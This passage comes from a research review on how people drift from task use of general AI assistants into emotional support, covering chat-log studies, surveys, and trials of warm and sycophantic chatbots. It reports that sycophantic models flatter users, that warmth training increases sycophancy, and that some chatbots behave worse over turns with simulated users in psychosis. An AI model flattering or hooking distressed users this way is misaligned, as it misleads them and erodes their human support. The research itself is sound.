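The labels are also a problem because the model had to assign one of the three roles to every exchange, with no option for "none of these". Anthropic warns about this kind of forced choice. The model's labels were correct for 72% of the exchanges that human annotators checked. Role-play made up 43.3% of companion use and mental health 24.3%, so much of what the researchers call companionship may be games and stories.

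ChatGPT's own style may also have affected the labels. The share of its messages that sounded human, for example by claiming feelings, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the data, while the share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. The labelling model read both sides of the conversation, so warmer replies could have led it to label more exchanges as companionship even if users were writing much as before.

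Changes in topic offer some support for a real shift. Conversations with GPT-4o were 19% more likely to be about mental health than those with the older GPT-3.5, and 52% less likely to be about programming. But the two models may have had different users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected gig workers' histories, which allow a better comparison because they follow the same people over time. The rise they found, however, was in "expressing", which is not necessarily emotional.

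Public chat datasets don't help much. WildChat contains about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of the users appear only once. Karnam and colleagues found only 837 who were active enough for their study. WildChat users also know that others will read their conversations, which may discourage them from sharing personal matters.

Researchers have obtained longer histories from people whose use went badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes some users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people prone to very long conversations may also be more likely to express romantic interest. A sample like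 this can show what extreme use looks like, but not how often ordinary use develops into it.

No study has yet followed a random sample of new accounts and applied the same emotional classifier in the first month and a later one, such as the sixth. It would need to report how many people's use became more personal, how many people's became less so, and how many stopped using the assistant. OpenAI already follows new accounts for six months and sorts their messages into 53 categories, but it has published only how much people write and how many categories they have tried. Its Signals data give monthly shares for all users combined. Anthropic's 2025 study did not analyze individual users. When Anthropic gave three outside research groups access to aggregate data in 2026, each study drew a new random sample, so none could follow the same person from month to month.

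## What people say in surveys, and why the figures are higher

In February 2026, one in five American chatbot users told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is about ten times the share of ChatGPT messages on relationships and personal reflection. The two figures are compatible because Pew counted people and OpenAI counted messages.

Survey results also vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review that put the share of AI users who use it for mental health between 3% and 70%, with 27% as the best estimate. Much of that range comes from differences in whom the researchers asked and what they counted as mental health use.

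### The main surveys

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's results for adults. Pew had covered teenagers a few months earlier in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, reached through their parents.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers a wider set of uses. Rainie and Husser ran the survey and wrote its questions with help from Washington Post journalists. The American Psychological Association asked about AI in its yearly stress survey, according to Век's *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

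Three other surveys deal with young people's mental health. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) covers Americans aged 12 to 21. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of secondary school students in England. *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* (Youth Endowment Fund) covers England and Wales.

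| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults, 20% of users |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Ever uses chatbots for companionship | 4% of adults, 8% of users |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers, autumn 2025 | Has ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% of teenagers |
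| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults online, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% of online adults |
| American Psychological Association, in Век | 3,132 US adults, July and August 2026 | Has ever used AI in a way that resembles therapy | 47% of users |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Has ever asked for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% of all |
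| Dolan | More than 24,000 students in England | Uses chatbots for mental health support | 2.7% of students |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales | Used chatbots for mental health support in the past year | 25% of teenagers |

### All people, or only users

Pew's two figures, 10% of American adults and 20% of chatbot users, describe the same people. The percentages differ because about half of American adults don't use chatbots. A headline that gives the 20% figure without saying "users" makes the group look twice as large as it is.

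The American Psychological Association's 47% is also a share of AI users. If half the adults in its survey used AI, as half of those in Pew's used chatbots, the 47% would be about 23% of all adults. That is still more than twice Pew's 10%, so counting only users explains just part of the gap.

Some samples contain more people with a reason to seek help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. A study reviewed in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* put the share at 49% among 499 American adults, all with a past or present mental health condition. These figures are useful for anyone treating such patients but would badly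 overstate use in the general population.

Surveys also often sample students and young jobseekers. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on the chatbots. *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,110 young jobseekers surveyed in South Korea had confided worries or private feelings to generative AI. That figure doesn't represent South Koreans in general, because a recruitment firm ran the survey and people looking for a first job are young, often anxious and already busy with application letters.

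### Ever, lately and regularly

A person who once asked ChatGPT about a bad day in 2023 can say yes to an "ever" question for the rest of their life. McBain and colleagues also asked how often young people sought such advice, which allows a comparison within one survey:

| How often | Share of those who had ever asked | Share of all aged 12 to 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | 100% | 19.2% |
| At least monthly | 42.8% | 8.2% |
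| At least weekly | 16.6% | 3.2% |
| Daily or almost daily | 5.8% | 1.1% |

The headline figure was almost one in five, but only about one in thirty asked for such advice every week. If emotional reliance means turning to an assistant repeatedly, the weekly figure is more relevant, though even weekly use may not amount to reliance.

The American Psychological Association's results show a similar drop from any use to regular use. Of all users, 47% had ever used AI in a therapy-like way. The share who did so regularly or often was 26% among users aged 18 to 29, 20% among those aged 30 to 45, 8% among those aged 46 to 61, and 3% among those aged 62 to 80.

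### What people think they are saying yes to

The Elon survey shows most clearly how much the figures depend on the definition. Its 27% are "AI companion users", meaning people who used AI chatbots at least occasionally and had done at least one of seven things with them in the past six months. One of the seven was amusing or entertaining themselves, which 66% of the group had done, so someone could qualify without treating a chatbot as a friend.

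Multiplying each use by 27% gives its share of all online adults:

| Use in the past six months | Share of "companion users" | Share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

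The 9% who discussed their feelings and the 5% who wanted company when lonely are very close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The two surveys seem to differ by a factor of nearly three, but their results agree when the questions are similar. Because people could tick several uses, it's impossible to tell from the table exactly how many would remain if entertainment didn't count, but the figure is between 10% and 27% of online adults.

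Even within the Elon sample, small differences in wording affected the results. When Rainie and Husser asked people to describe their relationship with AI, 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante". When the same people were asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. The earlier question had offered a middle option, a tool one sometimes has friendly conversations with, and 38% chose it. Some of them probably said yes to the second question because it lacked that option. Similarly, 32% ticked "discussing feelings" in a list of uses, but 50% agreed with the statement that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one covered personal problems as well as feelings.

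Other questions are broad in less obvious ways. Someone who only wanted advice about a landlord might say yes to Pew's "emotional support or advice". The American Psychological Association counted asking AI to help make sense of a therapist's recommendations, which is different from using AI as the therapist. A question can also be about when people use a chatbot rather than why. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework help and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. A girl who panics about a chemistry test and asks a chatbot for help with the chemistry is using it when stressed, but she may not want comfort from it.

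The two British surveys on mental health support from chatbots are harder to reconcile. The English study found 2.7%, while the Youth Endowment Fund's survey of England and Wales found 25%. With samples of this size, chance can't explain a ninefold gap, and neither can the inclusion of Wales. The setting of the question may matter. The Youth Endowment Fund also asked about other kinds of online support, and 53% of its teenagers had used at least one kind in the past year. Someone thinking about websites, apps and chatbots together may count a single question to a chatbot. In the English study, nearly all the students who used chatbots were also getting help from friends, family or professional services, and about two-thirds still wanted more. These students seem to have been actively seeking help, with casual users left out of the figure.

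People may also hide this kind of use. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. This gives users a reason to keep quiet. It is easier to be frank in an online questionnaire than with a parent, but some respondents who have used chatbots this way will still say they haven't.

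### Mostly general assistants

Few of these surveys asked which product people used for emotional support. McBain and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI as examples of chatbots, so people who answered yes could have used a general assistant or a companion app.

Still, companion apps are probably too small to account for much of the adult total. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Only 1% of them named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 27% for Gemini. The survey would not identify people who use ChatGPT mainly for work and another app for personal conversations. But most of the group seems to talk about personal matters with the same products that people use for recipes and spreadsheets.

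Frequent users are more likely to discuss their feelings with a chatbot. Among the companion users who used chatbots daily, 44% had done so, compared with 4% of those who used them a few times a year. This could be because people who bring more tasks to an assistant have more chances to bring up a worry, or because people who want to talk become daily users.

### From messages to people

With one assumption, the log figures can give a rough number of people. Chatterji and colleagues reported that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or roughly 26 each. If 1.9% of the messages were about relationships and personal reflection, that makes 342 million such messages a week. The number of people who sent them depends on how many each person sent:

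share of users = (26 × 1.9%) ÷ *k*

Here *k* is the average number of personal messages per week among users who send any. The numerator is about 49%.

| Personal messages each per week (*k*) | People | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 million | 49% |
| 2 | 171 million | 24% |
| 5 | 68 million | 10% |
| 10 | 34 million | 5% |
| 20 | 17 million | 2% |
| 50 | 7 million | 1% |

The same 1.9% of messages could mean that half of all users confide in ChatGPT in a given week or that one in a hundred does, depending on how many messages each of them sends. Five messages each would put the share at 10% of users, but the published figures don't support choosing five over another number, and a single conversation about a break-up can easily run to twenty.

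The youth survey offers a rough check. It found that 3.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds sought mental health advice every week. Another 5% did so monthly but not weekly, and about a quarter of them might do so in any given week, bringing the weekly total to about 4.5% of young people. McBain and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot, which would turn the 4.5% into about 7% of users. If 7% of ChatGPT's users sent all the personal messages, they would have to send about seven each a week. Young Americans are not typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide, and "mental health advice" differs from "relationships and personal reflection". But seven messages a week is plausible, so the survey and the logs can both be roughly right.

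An average also doesn't show how much the number of personal messages varies between users. If 1% of users sent 25 personal messages a week each, they would produce 175 million, about half the total. If everyone else who confided sent two a week, the remaining 167 million would come from about 84 million people, or 12% of users. Logs showing that a small group sends a large share of these messages are therefore consistent with a survey that finds the habit widespread.

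When researchers read conversations, the figure also depends on whether they count conversations or users' turns. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations from Replika and Character.AI and found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns.

The calculation covers a single week, while Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots this way. If the same 10% of users confided every week, the yearly figure would also be 10%. If a new random 10% did so each week, about a third of users would have confided within a month and nearly all within a year. Pew's figure of 20% of users is much closer to the first case, so most people who confide in a given week have probably done so before. The comparison is imperfect, because Pew's users are American and include people who don't use ChatGPT.

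### The Harvard Business Review ranking

In 2025, the Harvard Business Review published a ranking of uses of generative AI that put therapy and companionship first. Its author, Marc Zao-Sanders, based it on online forum posts, so it reflects what people write about in public, though people often quote it as proof that emotional support had become the main use of chatbots.

People don't post about everything they do. Suppose 9,000 people use a chatbot for recipes and 1,000 confide in it. If one recipe user in 1,000 posts about it and one confiding user in 50 does, the forum will hold 9 posts about recipes and 20 about confiding. A ranking based on those posts would put confiding first, although nine times as many people use the chatbot for recipes. Forums also attract people who are keen on the technology, and one active community can produce many similar posts.

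The order also depends on how uses are grouped. The ranking counts therapy and companionship as one use. If the compiler divides office work into emails, reports, coding and meeting notes, each of those can rank below therapy and companionship even if together they are many times larger. The ranking also doesn't show how large each use is, so the top one could account for 40% of all use or 4%.

Forum posts are good evidence that people use general assistants for comfort. They show how people describe this use and what they say they get from it, in more detail than a yes-or-no answer to a Pew survey. They can also suggest which questions a survey should ask, but they can't show how many people would answer yes.

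### Questions that researchers asked twice

A survey question can show a trend only if it is repeated in the same words with the same kind of sample. Comparing separate studies can easily suggest a false trend. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of its first-year applied psychology students had some experience of using chatbots for mental health support, and it contrasts this with 5% of 428 American students in early 2024. Psychology students may be unusually curious about using chatbots this way, so the difference does not establish an eightfold rise in two years.

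Pew has long asked whether people use AI, but it has results on emotional support and companionship only for 2026. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the wording from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". Growth in users alone would have raised the number of people seeking support. If 20% of users had done so at both dates, the share of all adults doing so would have risen from about 7% to 10%.

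The closest thing to a repeated question on emotional use comes from the American youth surveys. In February and March 2025, 13.1% of those aged 12 to 21 said they had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*). By November the figure was 19.2%. With about 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone would rarely produce a six-point gap.

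But the wording changed slightly between the two surveys. The first asked about "generative AI" and the second about "AI chatbots", and the second added "stressed" to the list of feelings. These changes may matter most for schoolchildren, who account for most of the rise. Given each survey's mix of ages, the share among those under 18 must have roughly doubled, from about 8% to 16%. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, and the earlier figure rests on just 147 people. The first survey also drew on two panels, while the second used only one of them.

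More surprisingly, the share of young Americans who asked a chatbot for such advice at least monthly stayed about the same, at 8.6% in early 2025 and 8.2% in November. The share who had asked for it, but less than once a month, rose from about 4.5% to 11%. Monthly users therefore fell from 65.5% to 42.8% of those who had sought such advice.

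## How a task conversation turns into emotional support

Surveys show that many people have turned to a chatbot for comfort, but not how they came to do it. Shi and colleagues reviewed existing studies, including some that members of their team had worked on, and argue that people usually start getting emotional support unintentionally, while using a chatbot for something else. This is much like how colleagues become friends after one mentions a personal problem and the other responds kindly. The paper also argues that this support is path-dependent, meaning that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. A good experience teaches people that the assistant can comfort them, so next time they turn to it sooner and to other people less.

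Shi and colleagues expect the pull to be stronger than it is between coworkers, because a coworker is sometimes busy or tired and an assistant never is. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. An accidental start and a lasting habit can also occur separately. Someone can stumble into a comforting exchange and forget about it, or go looking for comfort on purpose and form a habit.

The proposed path has seven steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

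| Step | In the email case | Best evidence | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task with emotional content | She asks for a firmer email to the colleague | Donated chat histories | Observed |
| An unprompted disclosure | She adds that it hurt | Users' recollections | Recalled, but not counted |
| A warm reply | The draft comes with some sympathy | Tests with simulated users | Observed |
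| A better experience than expected | She feels understood | Ratings after experimental chats | Partly inferred |
| A changed belief | She starts to see ChatGPT as something she can talk to | A four-week randomised trial | Observed in people told to chat |
| A return with a personal matter | She comes back to talk about the colleague | Interviews | Recalled, with the cause inferred |
| Habit | She opens the chat after every bad meeting | Diaries | Observed in people who already had the habit |

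The evidence for these steps comes from different groups of people. Nobody has yet watched the same users go through all seven.

### Inside the first conversation

People have many opportunities to mention a feeling while working on a task. In a study by Karnam and colleagues, drafting emails was the most common topic when participants used ChatGPT as an assistant, at about 11% of conversations. Across all uses, participants mentioned personal views or feelings in 10.7% of their turns, almost as often as they mentioned business or project information. These figures don't separate mentioning a feeling during a task from asking directly for advice, so we don't know how often people go from one to the other.

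The assistant's reply is easier to study, because researchers can script the user. In *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a language model played people with invented backgrounds who followed a planned sequence of disclosures, ranging from plain facts about their day to statements of emotional vulnerability. In one comparison, some simulated users opened up and then returned to practical matters, while others stayed practical throughout. Four assistants answered both kinds of user.

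The earlier disclosure still affected the replies after the subject changed. When the personal part of the conversation ended, the researchers found 38 differences from the all-practical version, counting each behaviour of each assistant separately. After four more practical turns, 30 were still detectable, at a median of 58% of their original size. In one conversation, a simulated student told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved to scheduling. When the student later needed to find the project's marking criteria, the model advised stopping and asking a trusted adult for help if the search set off another attack.

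A single deep disclosure seems to matter less than sustained disclosure. Making users' deepest disclosure deeper, while holding the overall amount fixed, made a difference in at most 8 of 416 comparisons, whereas having users disclose more and for longer made a difference in 85. One remark about being hurt, in the middle of an email request, may therefore have little effect on what follows.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a public collection of emotional support conversations. All eight offered more validation than the humans did. The models and humans differed most consistently in how their validation changed when the person seeking help stepped back from a painful subject. One human supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then just asked what the score was when the talk turned to the result. GPT-4.1 praised a simulated user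 for keeping a building budget tight, but after a vulnerable moment it responded to similar budget talk with "don't lose heart".

Language models judged all these replies, and the human and AI conversations were not about the same problems. More importantly, the simulated users disclosed whatever the plan specified, so the experiment can't show whether a sympathetic reply leads a real person to say more, which is the link that Shi and colleagues' account depends on most.

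There is some evidence from real users that the purpose of a conversation can change as it goes on. In its 2025 study, Anthropic noticed that longer coaching or counselling conversations with Claude "occasionally morph into companionship", although the user had come for something else. It did not report how often this happened. These conversations were personal from the start, and Anthropic had already removed requests to draft text, so the finding is evidence of a shift from guidance to companionship rather than of work tasks turning into emotional support.

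*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that in simulated mental health conversations, worrying behaviour by chatbots increased from turn to turn. It rose steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis and more gradually with depression or insecure attachment.

### After a good reply

Shi and colleagues say AI support often exceeds people's expectations. The closest experimental evidence is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important different kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted emotional support much more from the person than from the AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. They wanted practical advice about equally from both.

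In a second experiment, 391 other people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which actively agreed with them, or a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. People rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support but no better on practical information. An agreeable assistant can therefore supply what people mainly look for in friends and family. The pleasant surprise is still an inference, because the first experiment asked what people would value, not what they expected to get, and the second compared two assistants.

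A third experiment, with 592 people, provides evidence on path dependence. Those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative they would normally have asked. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough. These effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations) and concern what people expected, not whom they later contacted. Still, they fit the mechanism that Shi and colleagues describe, in which a good conversation with the assistant makes the next one with a person seem harder and less necessary.

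The best evidence for the change in belief comes from a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

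Each week, participants rated their chatbot on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Those with the warmer versions rated it 14.5 points closer to friend than those with the colder ones, although on average people still saw it as a tool. The difference was present after one week and then stayed about the same. Discussing emotional topics moved ratings another 5.7 points towards friend.

In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither a warm chatbot nor an emotional topic detectably changed their wish for AI companionship a month later. This is some evidence against the idea that one chance exchange can lead someone to seek emotional support from an assistant. But the researchers chose when the conversation happened, and a kind reply may mean more to someone who has just been humiliated at work.

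Shi and colleagues' main evidence for path dependence is the 28-day ChatGPT trial. People assigned to personal conversations came to prefer AI support more and human support less, while those assigned to non-personal topics hardly changed. Task use doesn't seem to alter people's preferences until something personal enters the conversation, which makes the uncounted second step more important.

### Coming back

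The fullest accounts of people returning with personal matters come from Vecchione and colleagues. Their six-month study included focus groups with seven people and exit interviews with eight, in addition to the 18 interviews and eight diaries. The study was open to users of companion apps, but all the participants used general assistants.

Most participants had started with work, school assignments, planning or looking things up. Later they asked about relationships, vented, looked for ways to cope or tried to diagnose themselves. Many had not noticed the change, and those who did rarely stopped as a result. One participant couldn't remember how it had begun and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

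Limited access to therapy was a major reason they continued. One participant had given up therapy because of the cost. Another couldn't afford $200, or even the reduced rate from an online therapy service. Others described unreliable insurance, waiting lists of several months, or losing access to therapy when their job situation changed. One who had moved to the United States struggled to find a therapist.

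Participants who had friends sometimes hesitated to confide in them, worrying that they would wear them out with complaints or burden friends who had troubles of their own. One felt judged even by people who weren't judging, but felt no shame with a chatbot. A remote worker with few outside contacts sometimes used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Most participants used a chatbot to fill gaps in their other support, such as when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bother a friend with.

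In the diaries, sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours once the habit had formed, and some people kept the chat open while they cooked or worked. One participant, who had built a romantic persona in ChatGPT, described something like withdrawal after cutting back.

Vecchione and colleagues recruited only people who already used chatbots for emotional support every week, so their study can't show how often people who start with tasks go on to seek emotional support. They also excluded anyone in acute distress. The diaries began after the change had happened, so participants had to describe the early steps from memory. Someone uneasy about confiding in a chatbot may find it more comfortable to remember the habit as one that developed gradually, without their noticing.

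They call the process relational drift, a term from *Cascades of Drift*, a preprint by the physician Wei (2026) on the mental health risks of long AI conversations. Relational drift is one of eight kinds that Wei lists, and they may compound one another. In epistemic drift, for example, constant validation slowly changes how people judge what is true, and in autonomy drift, people gradually stop relying on their own judgement. One kind can happen without the others. The woman with the difficult colleague could confide in ChatGPT every week and still decide for herself whether to report him.

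The donated histories support a weaker version of this story, in which people find more uses for ChatGPT over time. Karnam and colleagues used Shannon diversity to measure how widely each person's conversations were spread across topics, and it rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common topics to five or six. But this doesn't show that comfort during a task caused the later personal conversations. Someone who finds ChatGPT good at spreadsheets may ask it about a family quarrel even if it has never comforted them.

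### How many start by accident

Shi and colleagues base their claim that people come to emotional support unintentionally partly on a study of Reddit. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a forum about relationships with AI, which had more than 27,000 members. The study used a language model to record, among other things, how the relationship in each post had started.

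| How the relationship started | Share of all posts | Share of posts that gave a start |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | 10.2% | 61% |
| On purpose | 6.5% | 39% |
| Not stated | 83.3% | |

In 6.6% of all posts, people described an accidental start that began with using AI to get something done. These stories were about as common as all the deliberate starts combined. Some describe the change in detail, including one in which the user initiated most of it. This member opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding emoji and saying please and thank you, moved on to terms of endearment, and finally gave it a name.

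The posts suggest that accidental starts are common among people who end up in such relationships, but they don't show how likely that outcome is for someone who starts with a task. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people begin using an assistant for work and 100 begin by looking for a companion. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second become attached, accidental starts account for 60% of the attachments, but only 0.6% of the people who came for work became attached, compared with 40% of those who came for company.

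The percentages are also uncertain. They come from about 250 posts, and one person can write several. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the whole set of questions to a second language model, its answers agreed only moderately with the first model's. Members also have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for love. The researchers note that newcomers tend to introduce themselves by describing a relationship that grew "organically" and insisting that they aren't lonely or desperate.

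The forum does show that people can become strongly attached to general assistants. Posters named ChatGPT or OpenAI as the relationship platform in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, although Replika's users have their own forum.

### What the assistant contributes

Kirk and colleagues ran the cleanest test of warmth, because they changed the chatbot's manner without relying on instructions that users could override. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and they added or subtracted it in measured amounts. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user.

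On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions felt 10.3 points more understood than people with the colder ones and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance and were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Attachment peaked at about half the maximum warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 produced the most attachment. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

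The subject of the conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people assigned to politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled over the same period, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. This is good experimental support for the later part of the path, where confiding makes further confiding easier. But the reliance score may overstate the effect because it included acting on the chatbot's advice, and people have more to act on after discussing their marriage than after discussing British policy.

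In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions, which either validated them by agreeing, stayed neutral or challenged them. People generally remained more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeable version than with the neutral one. People also felt increasingly understood by the agreeable version over the three weeks.

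The researchers gave all the versions the same instructions on tone, so agreement itself seems to have an effect. But they picked dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreeing and staying neutral differ most, so the effect could be smaller with everyday questions.

People also like being agreed with. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

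Even one conversation can affect how people see a dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) in which people became less willing to consider their own part in a conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI. In the email case, this could make it harder for her to settle things with the colleague, which might give her more to talk to ChatGPT about. That last step is a guess, since she could equally talk to her sister if the conflict drags on.

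Warmth and validation tend to come together. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, especially when the user discloses something vulnerable. A developer who only wants a friendlier assistant may therefore get one that agrees too readily with people who are upset.

Shi and colleagues list memory across sessions among the features that can increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues randomised whether chatbots had this memory and found mostly no effect. Participants noticed the feature, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to earlier conversations and 33.0 when it didn't, but it moved their view of the chatbot only 3 points from tool towards friend. Warmth may create some of the same impression as memory, because people without the memory feature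 still found the warmer versions 13 points more personalised. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also felt increasingly understood, although their chatbots kept no memory between sessions.

Four weeks of short conversations may be too little for memory to matter. On the Reddit forum, people who had built up months of shared history described losing it as painful, and some kept logs and written descriptions of their companion's style so they could restore it.

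Karnam and colleagues classed 35.2% of audio turns as companionship, compared with 13.7% of other turns. Most of this difference is probably due to people choosing voice when they already want to chat, since randomly assigning voice in the 28-day ChatGPT trial did not clearly make users more emotional.

Constant availability is prominent in the interviews and in Shi and colleagues' argument, but none of these trials varied it. A test would have to restrict access, for example by closing the assistant to some users at night, and record whether they called someone, waited until morning or opened another app.

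Assistants also often end a reply with a question or an offer, which can lengthen a conversation the user was about to leave. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants complained that the chatbot always had to have the last word. In the donated histories, the share of multi-turn conversations in which the user took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues counted offers that would keep the conversation on the task, such as shortening the draft email, in the same way as offers that could make it personal, such as talking about how the colleague's behaviour felt.

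### Would they have looked for support anyway?

The accounts of unaffordable therapy and absent friends suggest another explanation, that the need for support may have come first and happened to surface during a work task. On this view, the woman with the difficult colleague would have found somewhere to talk anyway, such as a helpline, an online forum or a companion app. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said they wished they had a person to talk to instead of a bot. Shi and colleagues accept that lonely people are overrepresented among those who seek support from AI.

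Patterns of use don't show whether people stumble into emotional support or seek it out. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and that heavy AI users were eleven times as likely to have done so. This could be because heavy users have more chances to stumble into support, or because people with unmet needs seek it out and become heavy users as a result.

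In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people randomly assigned to a warm chatbot had, on average, the same needs beforehand as people assigned to a cold one. They still became more attached, and their wish for future AI companionship ended up 5.8 points higher. Need alone can't explain these differences. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, the effects of an agreeable chatbot were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks. This evidence is weaker, because the overall effects were small and a difference between subgroups would have been hard to detect.

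But in both trials, the researchers told people to talk to a chatbot and gave them the subject. The results show how a warm or agreeable assistant affects people who are already confiding in it, but not whether people who came for help with an email would have started confiding without the sympathetic line under the draft. People's need for support probably affects whether they open up more than the assistant's manner does, but its manner probably matters more to whether they come back.

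A company could test whether an assistant's warmth leads people to seek emotional support from it by randomly giving new users one of two versions. Both would help equally well with tasks, but only one would respond warmly when a user mentioned a feeling. If people who had started with work tasks were equally likely to bring personal problems to either version six months later, that would suggest they would have sought support anyway.

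## Randomised trials of weeks of daily use

In shorter experiments, researchers have paid people to talk to a chatbot on most days for three to five weeks. These trials are too brief to show gradual change, but they are the best evidence so far on whether regular conversations affect how lonely, dependent or sociable people are.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial, Fang and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT for 28 days in one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The neutral voice had a professional manner, and the engaging voice was more expressive in tone and content. People in the open-ended groups could discuss anything. The others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful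 for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

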